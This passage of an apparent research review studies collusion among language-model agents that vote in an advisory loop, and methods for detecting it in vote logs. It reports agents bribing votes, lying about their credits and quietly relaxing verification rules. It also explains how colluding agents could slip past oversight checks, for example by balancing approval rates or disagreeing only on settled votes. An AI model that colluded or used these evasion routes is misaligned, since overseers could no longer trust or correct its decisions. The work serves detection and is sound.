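For Claude and GPT-5-mini, changing the system moved the failure rate by 58 to 70 percentage points, while changing the model within a system moved it by 5 to 48. But the four Qwen models failed in 70% to 100% of runs under every system, and in the socialist system Claude's failure rate was 90 points lower than that of the three larger Qwen models. The conclusion therefore rests on two of the six models, and the worst system is different for each of those two. With only 8 to 12 runs per combination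 of model and system, the 30% rate for GPT-5-mini has a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%.

A run counted as a failure if the judge flagged at least one segment with enough severity and confidence. If all the segments came from the 180 runs in the main results, there were about 156 per run. At that length, flagging 1% of segments at random would mark 79% of runs as failures. The judge did fairly well on a sample of 200 segments that people had also labelled. People agreed with 82% of its flags, and it caught 74% of the cases they found. Even so, some of the difference between systems could come from longer transcripts in systems with more agents.

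It is also unclear how much of this corruption was collusion, because Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru do not report rates for each of their 14 categories. One category was collusion in procurement, but others, such as embezzlement and falsifying records, need only a single agent. Some of the corruption may not have arisen unprompted, since the experiment settings draw an "alignment" for each agent at random, which may mean that some agents started out less scrupulous than others. They planned to compare runs with and without private messages, which would have helped to isolate coordination, but had not yet done so.

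### Fifteen days of self-government

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of agents governing themselves. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. Agents could propose laws, which passed with 70% of the vote and then changed the simulation itself. Agents needed credits to stay alive and got some of them through grants that their peers voted on. They also regained "influence" when their proposals passed, so they had reasons to buy each other's votes. The written rules prohibited theft, violence and deception.

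Agents in the town run on Grok 4.1 Fast made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes before they all died within four days. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers against the records of votes and payments, and could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. One was an exchange of votes between Grok agents. The other was a payment in the mixed town, which the recipient publicly repudiated and refunded, so no bribe succeeded.

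This is the closest thing to spontaneous vote trading in any of these experiments, and it suggests that agents propose such trades far more often than they carry them out. But some of the offers may not have been entirely spontaneous, because the role descriptions encouraged hard bargaining: one agent was told to broker secrets, and another was advised to use "credit leverage". Nakamura and colleagues similarly distinguish the collusion that a prompt specifies from the collusion that agents display. The count of two also includes only explicit deals, so it would miss two agents that quietly went easy on each other's proposals.

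In the town run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no crime, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour, although the prompt told them not to "simply vote 'for' everything". In the mixed town, the share was near 55%. Akkil and colleagues classify anything above 85% as rubber-stamping, and nothing in their account suggests that the agents had agreed to vote this way. The Claude agents also produced more confirmed lies than any other town, with 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none while the ledger showed that it had some.

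Agents also appeared to behave differently depending on which other agents were around them. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when surrounded by other Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. If that holds more generally, we can learn rather little about how a stakeholder agent will behave in a mixed loop by testing it alone or among copies of itself. Akkil and colleagues present one representative run per town and do not claim to have ranked the models.

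### Did the experiments make collusion pay?

A sceptic could fairly object that Shi, Zhang and Yang's experiment pushed its agents to collude. It gave them a rule they could not follow, rewarded them for ignoring it and used feedback that treated obedience as a mistake. A human clerk who can never obtain the full paperwork might well start accepting summaries too. Cahyono largely agrees. He considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow, and treats it as a real problem only if it persists. His results also support the objection, because pairs that were not told to collude never did so without a reward.

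The objection limits what the 94% means, but the result is still relevant because real organisations also write rules that are hard or impossible to follow, and then reward people for getting things done. A school might require the parent's agent to get a parent's confirmation before it approves any change of plan, even when parents take days to reply and lessons start in an hour. That agent would face much the same conflict as Alice and Bob, the two agents in the verification game.

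Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion among Gemini-3.7-Flash agents fell from 72% to zero when researchers rewarded them simply for accepting, instead of for accurate verdicts. Reward alone may therefore not fully explain collusion. The newspaper suggests that agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving accuracy. This evidence is weak because it covers one model and comes from a press report. If it is right, an obvious bonus for approval would be less dangerous than a score that looks sensible but happens to favour approval.

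The experiments with voting agents are less open to the charge of entrapment, since none punished agents as directly for following the rules. They also produced the least evidence of collusion, which is roughly what the sceptic would predict.

### Agents with opposed principals

In Shi, Zhang and Yang's verification game, Alice loses nothing by approving Bob's work, whereas a parent's stakeholder agent fails at its job if it approves a lesson the parent dislikes. The AGL also gives its agents no common reward. Both differences should make collusion less likely than in the verification game, and there is no good reason to expect anything close to 94%.

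However, the agents could easily end up with a common reward. Suppose the operator scores every agent on how often the tutor follows the loop's recommendation, a natural measure of whether the advice is useful. All the agents would then gain from recommendations that the tutor already favours, and an agent that kept objecting would lower everyone's score. This would resemble the verification game fairly closely, with the principal's policy in place of the evidence rule.

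Opposed interests alone offer limited protection against collusion. Studies in Cahyono's review found that language-model agents acting as rival sellers collude on prices, because rivals can still gain together at the customers' expense. Stakeholder agents are in a similar position whenever two of them can trade votes in a way that harms a third.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), three simulated workers elected one of themselves every year to set everyone's taxes. Two of them repeatedly voted each other into office and kept their utilities at around $8,000, while the third worker's stayed about 25% lower. The two had no shared reward. But the candidates published their tax plans before each vote, and majority rule was the agreed procedure, so this was an open coalition and not collusion. The votes alone could not show the difference, because a secret pact between the same two workers would have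 produced the same votes.

A stakeholder agent can also fail its principal without colluding, by giving way too easily to the other agents. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models as agents that act for one party while talking to another whose interests may conflict, and found that the models differed sharply in how loyal they stayed. Developers train language models to help whoever they are talking to, but a representative should put its principal first. An agent that gives way too easily would approve too much whenever it is in contact with the others, and its votes could resemble mutual leniency even if the agents had made no deal.

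None of these experiments combines agents that represent opposed principals, rules they can follow, a ban on private deals, and enough rounds for habits to form. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), for instance, has only parts of this design. Each negotiating party has its own utility and its own threshold for a deal, votes without seeing the other votes in that round, and writes down its private reasoning separately from its public answer. The evidence so far makes unprompted collusion in an advisory loop plausible, particularly where some score favours agreement, but it gives no usable estimate of how often collusion would happen.

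## What would collusion leave in the vote record?

When agents collude, one agent's vote depends on another's. That dependence should leave a pattern across many decisions, even if each vote looks ordinary on its own. The AGL's ledger holds most of the data an oversight agent would need to find this pattern, but the oversight agent would have to see individual votes. It couldn't compare one agent with another using only totals, with or without privacy noise.

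Researchers have tried only some of the relevant measures on language-model agents. The others come from reasoning about what colluding agents would have to do.

| Form of collusion | Pattern in the log | Measure | Tried on language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bloc | Members agree more often than their approval rates predict | Cohen's kappa, voting-bloc entropy | Only simpler bloc measures |
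| Vote trade | One agent returns another's support within a few decisions | Reciprocity rate | Only a simpler version |
| Mutual leniency | Agents give conditional approvals where they would normally reject | Reciprocity rate, counting missing rejections as support | No |
| Vote trade aimed at close decisions | Agreement is higher where it can change the result | Agreement gap | No |
| Staged disagreement | Agents disagree only where it can't change the result | Agreement gap | No |
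| Any collusion that succeeds | Recommendations move towards the coalition's interests | Outcome gap | Yes, in tasks with a known best result |
| Collusion that starts partway through | The pattern of who agrees with whom changes suddenly | Change-point test | Researchers have seen the change but not applied the test |

Two other forms of collusion might leave the votes looking normal. If agents get the tutor to stop offering a type of lesson, that type becomes rarer in the candidate list. If one agent has a private understanding with the negotiation agent, that agent wins too many of the decisions that the voting rule leaves open. An auditor could count those decisions and compare each agent's wins with what the declared tie-breaking rule would produce.

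### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a parent's agent and an institution's agent (which votes on the school's behalf) each approve 60% of lessons, counting conditional approvals as approvals. If they voted independently, they would both approve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of lessons and both reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. They would therefore agree on 52%, but in the log they agree on 70%.

| Out of every 100 lessons | Independent voting | The log |
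|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 36 | 45 |
| Both reject | 16 | 25 |
| Only the parent's agent approves | 24 | 15 |
| Only the institution's agent approves | 24 | 15 |

Cohen's kappa expresses this excess agreement as a single number. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest excess that was possible:

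$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 0 means that the agents agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always agree. The kappa for these two agents is a little over one third.

Kappa can't show whether the two agents are colluding. The 18 extra agreements could come from a private deal, from the parent and the school wanting the same things for certain types of lesson, or from both agents running on the same model.

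Kappa is at least better than raw agreement, which can be very high simply because agents approve almost everything. In the Claude town of *Emergence World*, 98% of votes were in favour. Two agents that each approve 98% of proposals at random will agree on about 96% of them, so 96% agreement would give a kappa of roughly zero.

A low kappa doesn't rule out collusion between two agents either. If one approves 60% of lessons and the other 90%, they can agree on at most 70%, because the second must approve at least 30% of the lessons that the first rejects, measured as a share of all lessons. Expected agreement by chance is 58%, so their kappa can't exceed 0.12/0.42, or about 0.29, however closely they coordinate.

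### Checks on one agent at a time

In the example, the parent's agent and the institution's agent each approve 60% of lessons whether or not they coordinate. Only the joint counts differ between the two columns of the table. Any check that looks only at individual agents' totals would therefore miss the coordination, including a drift test that compares each agent's approval rate this month with its rate last month.

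Colluding this invisibly takes some care. Suppose the two agents start from independent voting and then trade approvals, with each supporting nine lessons per 100 that it would otherwise have rejected. Their agreement rises from 52% to 70%, as in the log, but each agent's approval rate also rises from 60% to 69%, which a drift test might detect. To keep their rates at 60%, the agents also have to reject some lessons they would have approved, for instance by jointly blocking lessons that a third agent wants. Single-agent checks can therefore catch crude vote trading, but not a pair whose extra approvals and rejections balance.

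Outlier filters have a different weakness, which is that they can miss outliers in small groups. With a threshold of two standard deviations, Jansen and Verdot's filter would never flag anyone in a loop of four or five agents. Even if four agents give a lesson the same score and the fifth gives a very different one, the fifth score is exactly two standard deviations from the average, because it pulls the average towards itself and widens the spread.

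A lower threshold could make the filter worse. Suppose three colluding agents score a lesson at 90 out of 100, and the other two give it 50 and 40. The average is 72 and the standard deviation is about 22. The colluders' scores are 0.8 standard deviations above the average, while the score of 40 is 1.4 below it. A filter set at one standard deviation would discount the honest score of 40 and keep all three colluding scores.

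### Returned favours

A vote trade should show up as support that one agent returns soon after receiving it. For agents A and B, the reciprocity rate is:

*how often B supports A's priorities after A has recently supported one of B's, minus how often B supports A's priorities otherwise.*

Suppose 50 decisions in a school year involve a priority of the parent's agent. In 20 of them, the parent's agent had recently supported something the teacher's agent wanted, and the teacher's agent approved 16 (80%). It approved 15 of the other 30 (50%). The reciprocity rate is the difference, 30 percentage points. A trade needs two sides, so the auditor should also calculate the rate with the agents' roles swapped.

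The subtraction keeps two agents that simply like each other's proposals from looking reciprocal, as they would under Hota and Jokinen's measure, which doesn't include it. Such agents score close to zero because each supports the other whether or not it has just received support. But a perfectly kept bargain is also hard to find this way. If A always supports B's priorities, there are no cases where B has gone without A's support to compare with, and the auditor has to fall back on kappa.

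The measure also assumes that the auditor knows each agent's priorities. Legislators signal theirs by sponsoring bills, but lessons in the AGL have no sponsors. The ledger stores a confidence score for each vote, so high-confidence approvals could serve as a rough substitute, although an agent could hide a priority by reporting low confidence.

An approval is only a favour if the agent would otherwise have rejected the lesson. In *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading*, Guerrero and Matter (2016) estimate this from the votes of US legislators. They first infer each legislator's political position from votes with lopsided results, where there is little reason to trade. They use that position to predict how likely the legislator is to vote yes on each bill. If a legislator votes yes on a narrowly decided bill despite a low predicted probability, and someone else sponsored the bill, they count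 a deviation in the sponsor's favour. Finally, they check whether sponsors return such deviations more often than they would if the deviations were independent of each other.

Their index has the same form as kappa:

$$\ell = \frac{t - \bar{t}_0}{1 - \bar{t}_0}$$

Here $t$ is the observed level of trading and $\bar{t}_0$ is its average in simulated records with random deviations. A positive value suggests vote trading in the chamber as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the returned deviations were real trades.

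An oversight agent could borrow the method but would have to change how it calculates $t$. Guerrero and Matter double the number of legislators with at least one returned deviation and divide by the total number of deviations. They chose this low count because counting every returned deviation overstated trading in their simulations. It works in a chamber with hundreds of members, but in a loop with four agents the numerator can't exceed eight. In a log with 200 deviations, $t$ would therefore be at most 0.04, however much the agents traded. Counting the matched favours within each pair would make more sense in such a small group, but the oversight agent would then need new simulations to estimate how many matches occur by chance.

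Agents practising mutual leniency avoid rejecting each other's lessons. If conditional approvals count as approvals, as in the kappa example, a rejection softened into a conditional approval is recorded as support. The auditor should therefore also count conditional votes separately. An agent that conditionally approves one partner's lessons but rejects similar lessons from everyone else is behaving differently from one that is cautious with everyone.

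### Votes that could change the result

A traded vote has no effect if the lesson would have passed anyway, so colluding agents should agree more often when their votes can change the recommendation. A decision is *open* for a pair of agents if they could change the recommendation by changing one or both of their votes while all other votes stayed the same, and *closed* otherwise. The measure is the pair's agreement rate on open decisions minus its rate on closed ones.

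Counting a decision as close whenever the final vote was close would badly bias the measure in a loop of five agents. Any 3–2 result contains ten pairs of agents, and only four of those pairs agree (three pairs in the majority and one in the minority). Independent agents that each approve half the time therefore agree on 50% of all decisions, but on only 40% of those that end 3–2. An honest pair would seem to avoid agreement on close votes, and a colluding pair might look normal. The definition works tolerably in a large chamber, where two members barely affect the margin, and Guerrero and Matter define a narrow vote as one decided by five votes or fewer.

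Classifying decisions by the other three agents' votes avoids this problem. Under a simple majority, a decision is open for the pair if the other three split 2–1 and closed if they are unanimous. If voters are independent, the pair agrees equally often in both groups.

Honest agents will probably agree more on closed decisions than on open ones, since an uncontroversial lesson tends to get everyone's approval. A pair that agrees more on open decisions is therefore unusual. But before inferring collusion, a reviewer would need to rule out that the two principals just happen to share a view on the questions that divide everyone else.

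The same gap could expose agents that disagree for show. Suppose two agents each approve 60 lessons out of 100 and agree on 52, as chance predicts, so their kappa is 0. Their votes could have affected the result on 40 of the 100 lessons, and they agreed on 32 of those (80%). They agreed on only 20 of the other 60 (33%), a gap of 47 percentage points. Agents that knew an auditor was monitoring their kappa could produce such a record by disagreeing when the outcome was already settled.

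It is less clear whether they could do this in the AGL. Its agents vote privately and at the same time, so they would have to predict which decisions will be close. They might predict this fairly well if they can read past votes and the same types of lesson keep coming up. If they can't predict it, they may coordinate on lopsided votes too, to be safe. Guerrero and Matter make a similar point about legislators, who may gather more support than they need because they are unsure how others will vote. This uncertainty would shrink the gap without reducing the collusion.

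The auditor also has to apply the loop's actual decision rule. Under a hierarchy that puts the regulator first, most pairs of agents can't change the outcome once the regulator's agent has rejected a lesson, however evenly the votes split.

No published experiment seems to have measured either pattern in the votes of language-model agents, so both remain derivations.

### Who gains

Successful collusion should also change the recommendations. The outcome gap is the average benefit that the coalition's principals get from the actual recommendations, minus the average benefit they would have got if every agent had voted according to its own principal's policy. Because policies in the AGL are private, only an auditor with access to the agents' local logs could calculate the second average.

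Nakamura and colleagues measured outcomes directly in language-model agents, using cooperative tasks with a stated joint objective. They checked whether some agents pursued a hidden objective of their own and how much this harmed the joint one. They measured actions because agents can discuss a plan without carrying it out. A long record makes it harder to trace a bad result to a particular agent's earlier action. An advisory loop has the same difficulty and also lacks an agreed objective function.

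A cruder version needs no private data and measures only how often each agent's proposals pass. In the coin-toss example, one traded vote raised a proposer's success rate from 69% to 88%, so an agent that traded on every proposal would stand out. If it traded on only one in five, its success rate would rise to about 72.5%, which chance could easily produce over a school year.

Unequal outcomes also have more innocent explanations than the other patterns do. A parent's agent may win more often because the tutor has learned what the family likes and now offers more of it. The pattern in the geometry example didn't require any coordination either. A gap in outcomes shows which agents benefit, and so which pairs are worth examining more closely with the other measures.

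### A sudden change

If collusion starts partway through a log, averages over the whole log understate it. Suppose two agents each approve 60% of lessons, and they agree on 52% of decisions in the first half of the log and 64% in the second. Their kappa is 0.25 in the second half but 0.125 overall.

A change-point test looks for the date when a pair of agents' agreement rate changed. For every possible date, it subtracts the rate before that date from the rate after it, then divides by the difference that chance would typically produce with that many decisions. It keeps the date with the largest result. To check whether chance could explain that result, the auditor shuffles the order of the decisions many times and repeats the search on each shuffled log. If the real log gives a larger value than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the pair's agreement rate probably changed.

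Experiments suggest that unprompted collusion can start this way. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reran Shi, Zhang and Yang's verification game. Pairs running on the model Qwen3.6-27B never both accepted in the first episode, but they did so 65% of the time over ten episodes and nearly always in the last four.

Luo and colleagues also use a rule that works as a simple change-point detector. They count collusion as *converged* if both agents accept in an episode no later than the sixth and at most one episode after it breaks the pattern. By this rule, collusion converged in all ten of their test sequences before they trained the model to stop colluding.

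Once an auditor has a date, they can check what happened just before it. Luo and colleagues report that in the verification game, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before their first improper acceptance. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in their next verdict 64% of the time after writing such a note, and 11% of the time after writing a different one. In a governance loop, the date might instead match a new scoring system, a change in a principal's policy, or an update that moved two agents onto the same model.

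Collusion in the verification game is easy to detect because each agent's acceptance rate climbs from zero, so a drift test on either agent would have caught it. Agents that vote in groups can be much less steady to begin with. In Hota and Jokinen's mixed groups, agents moved into or out of the winning bloc in 39% of consecutive rounds, so a single switch of allies in a record like that is very weak evidence of collusion.

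### Blocs and voting-bloc entropy

Pairwise measures become hard to use when several agents coordinate. An auditor can instead treat the agents as a network, link any two that vote alike more often than expected by chance, and look for clusters. Voting-bloc entropy summarises the clusters in one number. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) defines the measure for blockchain organisations, where one person may hold many accounts and separate holders may vote together. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from voting histories.

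The calculation has two steps. The first groups voters whose interests align, using their past votes as evidence. The second measures how evenly voting power is spread over the groups. One option for the second step, called min-entropy, depends only on the largest bloc:

$$H_{\min} = -\log_2(\text{largest bloc's share of the voting power})$$

Four agents with equal weights and no blocs have a min-entropy of 2 bits. If two of them form a bloc, the largest share doubles to one half and the min-entropy falls to 1 bit. Below 1 bit, a single bloc holds a majority. Shannon entropy is an alternative that takes all the blocs into account, and it falls from 2 bits to 1.5 in the same case.

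Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, a large blockchain organisation that votes on proposals twice. The first vote is a "temperature check" meant to build consensus, so they expected the second to be more uniform. In windows of ten proposals, average min-entropy fell from 0.78 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, which corresponds roughly to the largest bloc growing from 58% to 63% of the voting power.

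So the measure correctly responded to agreement, but the agreement came from legitimate discussion. Fábrega and colleagues would not see this as a failure, because they set out to measure how concentrated decision-making is. They deliberately treat voters with aligned interests as one entity, whether or not those voters have a deal. For an oversight agent, low entropy is a reason to ask why certain agents vote together.

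Fábrega and colleagues also describe several other ways blocs can form or seem to grow. Voters who don't care about the outcome and rarely vote end up in one large group, which they call the "inactivity whale". In an advisory loop, agents whose principals have stopped updating their policies might drift into a bloc of routine approvals. Bundling several proposals into one vote also hides disagreements, so a loop that votes on whole weekly plans will show larger blocs than one that votes on single lessons. Some proposals, such as security fixes, are popular with everyone. They suggest giving these less weight or leaving them out.

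The method needs adjusting for small groups. In their survey of 34 organisations, Fábrega and colleagues used an algorithm that always sorts voters into three clusters, for those who tend to vote yes, no or abstain. With only four agents, at least two must share a cluster, so min-entropy could never exceed 1 bit even if all four voted independently. It would be safer to link agents only when their kappa passes some threshold. The auditor could then shuffle each agent's votes across decisions, which preserves every approval rate, and see how often blocs of the same size appear by chance.

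Group size has already produced one misleading result for language-model agents. Hota and Jokinen report that the voting network was more than twice as dense in same-model groups (0.25) as in mixed ones (0.11), and interpret this as agents endorsing one another more. But each agent had one vote per round, so five agents can fill 5 of the 20 possible links between them (0.25), and ten agents can fill 10 of 90 (0.11). These match the reported values, so the difference probably reflects only the number of agents.

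### Testing the measures

Mutual approval is the pattern researchers have tested most thoroughly on language-model agents. The test was possible because new agents in the verification game start by rejecting, so any joint acceptance is a departure from a known default. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets but dropped both, because new agents there had no competitive default and he couldn't tell lasting collusion from inertia. An advisory loop resembles those markets more than the verification game, because nobody knows in advance how often an honest parent's agent and an honest teacher's agent should agree.

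A proper test would therefore need logs in which the experimenter knows who colluded, alongside honest logs that look suspicious. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) uses this kind of design to test detectors that read a model's internal activity. Groups of agents discuss a choice over four rounds and then vote between two options. From some round onwards, some agents may have private instructions to steer the group unnoticed. The honest comparisons include agents that coordinate harmlessly in a private channel, agents that refuse the instructions, agents that openly state a preference, and groups pushed towards the same option by cost pressure.

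The same cases would be a good test of kappa and the other vote measures, although each group would have to vote many times instead of once. The experimenter would also have to decide whether an attempt counts as collusion if the colluders don't all end up voting for their target. A detector that reads messages might catch an abandoned attempt even if it left no trace in the votes.

Software bugs can also distort the analysis of real logs. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) applies statistics to the record of an incident involving a message board that OpenAI's agents used. Every unexplained zero in the analysis turned out to come from a bug, and fixing each bug changed the results. If an oversight agent reports that two stakeholder agents never returned a favour in a year, someone should check the code before accepting the result.

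## How has collusion been found in human voting and bidding records?

Economists have found collusion in human records mainly by comparing occasions when colluders should behave differently from honest people with similar occasions when collusion would bring no benefit. This method has worked very well for sumo wrestlers and fairly well for figure skating judges, but poorly for the Eurovision Song Contest, where countries that like each other's music vote much as colluding countries would.

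### Wrestlers who needed one more win

In a sumo tournament, each wrestler fights 15 bouts. A wrestler who finishes with eight wins rises in the rankings, and one who finishes with seven falls. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that the eighth win is worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win, and that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. On the last day, a wrestler with seven wins has about $33,000 a year at stake, while an opponent who already has eight risks about $10,000. Both can profit if the opponent loses on purpose and gets something in return.

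Duggan and Levitt analysed about 32,000 sumo bouts fought between 1989 and 2000. If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. Wrestlers who needed a win on the last day won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points one day earlier and 11 points two days earlier, and it was absent on the eleventh day. It remained when they compared only bouts between the same two wrestlers, which rules out differences in skill. Fixing an even bout raises one wrestler's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so an excess of 25 points would mean that about half of these last-day bouts were fixed.

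A wrestler with more at stake may simply try harder, so Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two wrestlers met. The wrestler who had needed to win the first bout won about 7 percentage points less often than expected, and results were back to normal by the meeting after that. The drop followed bouts he had won, while after a loss his results in the next meeting were about the same as in the surrounding ones. Extra effort in the first bout would not explain this pattern, but it makes sense if he lost the next bout on purpose in return for the earlier win.

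Wrestlers seem to have given back only some of the extra wins. Duggan and Levitt estimate about two thirds, but their averages for the last three days (15 points gained, 7 lost at the next meeting) suggest closer to half. Either way, the future losses would not fully compensate opponents for losing now, so Duggan and Levitt suspect that wrestlers also paid in cash, but have no evidence of it.

Several other comparisons also point to fixing:

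- The excess disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of match-fixing.
- It also disappeared when the opponent was in the running for a prize and so had his own reason to win.
- Some pairs of stables, the training houses where wrestlers live, seem to have had standing arrangements. Wrestlers from either stable did unusually well against the other when they needed a win.

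Wrestlers who meet often should collude more, because they can punish each other more easily for breaking a deal. An earlier working paper by Duggan and Levitt reported this pattern, but in the published version the effect was small, in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

### What the insiders said

Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. Duggan and Levitt checked whether the two groups' results differed. The table shows how many percentage points more often wrestlers won when they needed a win than in bouts where neither wrestler needed one.

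| Opponent | Needy wrestler named as corrupt | Needy wrestler not named | Needy wrestler named as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named as corrupt | 26 | 27 | −1 |
| Not named | 27 | 18 | 4 |
| Named as clean | 4 | −3 | 2 |

None of the five results that involve a clean wrestler differs significantly from zero. If effort explained the excess, clean wrestlers should have shown it too, unless they cared unusually little about promotion. The insiders had watched many of the same bouts, so their lists aren't completely independent of the results. But for that to explain the pattern, they would have had to identify the right wrestlers just by watching. The 18-point excess among wrestlers whom nobody named suggests that the lists of corrupt wrestlers were far from complete.

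Police found firmer evidence in 2011, in text messages where wrestlers arranged the results of bouts, and the Japan Sumo Association cancelled a tournament. The messages concerned later bouts, but they showed that wrestlers did make such deals.

### Skating judges and their compatriots

Figure skating is closer to an advisory loop because a panel votes on someone else's performance. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges favour skaters from their own country. That alone isn't collusion, and a parent's agent is likewise supposed to favour the parent. The other judges' scores are more informative about collusion.

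Zitzewitz compared the scores that the same skaters received with and without a compatriot on the panel. The sample covered 2,976 performances at 16 events in the two seasons up to 2002. When a skater had a compatriot on the panel, the judges from other countries gave higher scores as well. They accounted for 70% to 75% of the skater's total advantage, according to Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*

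The compatriot raised the score about three times as much as each other judge did, but there were many more of the others. On a panel of nine, if each of the eight other judges adds 1 unit and the compatriot adds 3, the compatriot's share of the advantage is

$$\frac{3}{3 + 8} = 27\%.$$

Comparing judges with one another can therefore understate bias, because it treats the other judges as an honest baseline when they may have joined in. The compatriot's score is only 2 units above the others', which suggests an advantage of 2/9 = 0.22 units in the panel's average. The true advantage is 11/9 = 1.22 units, more than five times as large.

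Zitzewitz also tried every way of dividing the ten most represented countries into two blocs. The best fit put Canada, Germany, Italy and the United States in one bloc and France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine in the other, with China and Japan in neither. These blocs resemble the ones that allegedly decided the pairs event at the 2002 Olympics, even though he excluded that event from the calculation. The French judge in that event said her federation had pressed her to back the Russian skaters, and that a Russian judge would support France's ice dancers in return. She later withdrew the statement.

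### Could the judges have been honest?

Zitzewitz found that when a skater's compatriot joined the judging panel, only the judges' subjective marks rose. Under the scoring system that skating adopted after 2002, part of the score comes from a formula for the difficulty of the programme, and officials make fixed deductions for obvious faults such as falls. Neither of these changed when a compatriot joined the panel, so it is unlikely that the marks rose because skaters performed better in front of a compatriot.

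Shared taste can't easily explain the result either. A French judge who admires Russian skating should admire it whether or not a Russian judge is on the panel.

Courtesy is harder to exclude, because judges might go easy on a colleague's compatriots without expecting anything in return. But skaters also gained 0.09 points from having a compatriot on the panel for a different discipline at the same event, compared with 0.39 points for a compatriot on their own panel. A trade across disciplines, like the one alleged in 2002, would produce this smaller gain, but courtesy to a colleague on the same panel would not.

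The data can't show whether a compatriot on the panel gives a skater an unfair advantage or cancels an unfair disadvantage that the skater suffers on other panels. Zitzewitz can show that the scores depend on who is judging, but not which scores are right. An oversight agent without access to the agents' private policies would have much the same trouble.

Ski jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but the other four judges offset this by lowering their scores very slightly, which leaves the jumper no better off (Zitzewitz, 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). Ski jumping's international federation appoints the judges and tends to pick the least biased, while in skating the national federations choose them and tend to pick the most biased. A loop in which families and schools bring their own assistants is closer to the skating arrangement.

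### When the judges became anonymous

After the 2002 scandal, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped disclosing which judge gave which score. It argued that anonymity would undermine deals because a judge could secretly break a promise. Critics replied that outsiders could no longer check the judges. In principle, either effect could have been larger.

Zitzewitz compared the 16 earlier events with 23 events that used the same scoring system but kept the judges anonymous. The total advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was about 20% larger under anonymity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average panel size also grew from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which should have diluted each judge's influence. There is therefore no sign that anonymity reduced bias and vote trading, and only weak evidence that it made them worse. In a 2014 article, Zitzewitz gives the 20% figure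 without mentioning that it was not statistically significant, and concludes that transparency is the better approach.

Anonymity also made the analysis itself harder. Zitzewitz could still measure the total advantage, because he could work out which countries had judges on each panel. He could no longer measure directly how much came from the compatriot and how much from everyone else, which is the split that distinguishes national bias from vote trading. (An oversight agent that saw only the AGL's vote totals would face a similar limit.)

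The ISU resumed publishing each judge's scores before the 2016–17 season. Dumoulin and Mercier note in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that it later suspended two Chinese judges whom it suspected of favouring Chinese skaters at the 2018 Olympics. That case concerned favouritism towards compatriots rather than trades between countries.

### Eurovision pacts or shared taste?

In the Eurovision Song Contest, each country awards 12 points to its favourite foreign song, 10 to the next, and then 8 down to 1. Commentators have long complained that neighbouring countries reward each other. *Comparison of Eurovision Song Contest Simulation with Actual Results Reveals Shifting Patterns* (Gatherer, 2006) tested this by simulating each contest 100,000 times with random votes. It classed a pair of countries as collusive if, over about five years, each gave the other a higher average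 score than in 95% of the simulations.

Between 1991 and 1995, Cyprus gave Greece an average of 11.6 points out of 12, and Greece gave Cyprus an average of 10.4. Both averages were well above the threshold of 5.6.

Chance alone would produce few such pairs. Twenty countries form 190 pairs, and if votes were random, both directions would pass in about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, or roughly half a pair on average in each five-year period. Gatherer found four pairs in 1991–1995.

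The more serious problem is that honest votes aren't random. A good song gets high scores from nearly everyone, and countries with similar languages or music may like each other's songs year after year. Gatherer assumes that song quality evens out over a long period, but five years is not very long. Two of his four pairs in 1991–1995 included Ireland, which won three times in a row in those years. He accepts that Ireland's high scores from Malta and the Netherlands could simply reflect its popularity across Europe.

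Ginsburgh and Noury (2008), in *The Eurovision Song Contest. Is voting political or cultural?*, accounted for song quality and taste when they used 4,074 votes cast between 1975 and 2003 to predict how many points one country would give another. Their predictors included the song's average score from other countries, the distance between the two countries' languages, measures of national culture, and the points the recipient had given the voter the year before. A country that reciprocates votes should give more points to countries that supported it the previous year.

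Without the language and culture measures, each point received the year before was associated with an extra 0.026 points in return. This was statistically significant but tiny, since even a full 12 points would correspond to only 0.3 extra points. Including those measures reduced the figure to 0.014, which was not significant. Ginsburgh and Noury conclude that the apparent vote trading is sincere voting, driven by quality and cultural closeness.

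This conclusion is probably right for most countries, but the test can't rule out trading. The standard error is 0.013, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.014 runs from about −0.01 to 0.04, which includes the original 0.026. The estimate is also an average over all pairs of countries, so a pact between two of them would barely affect it. Greece and Cyprus share a language and much of their culture, and both explanations predict they will exchange high scores.

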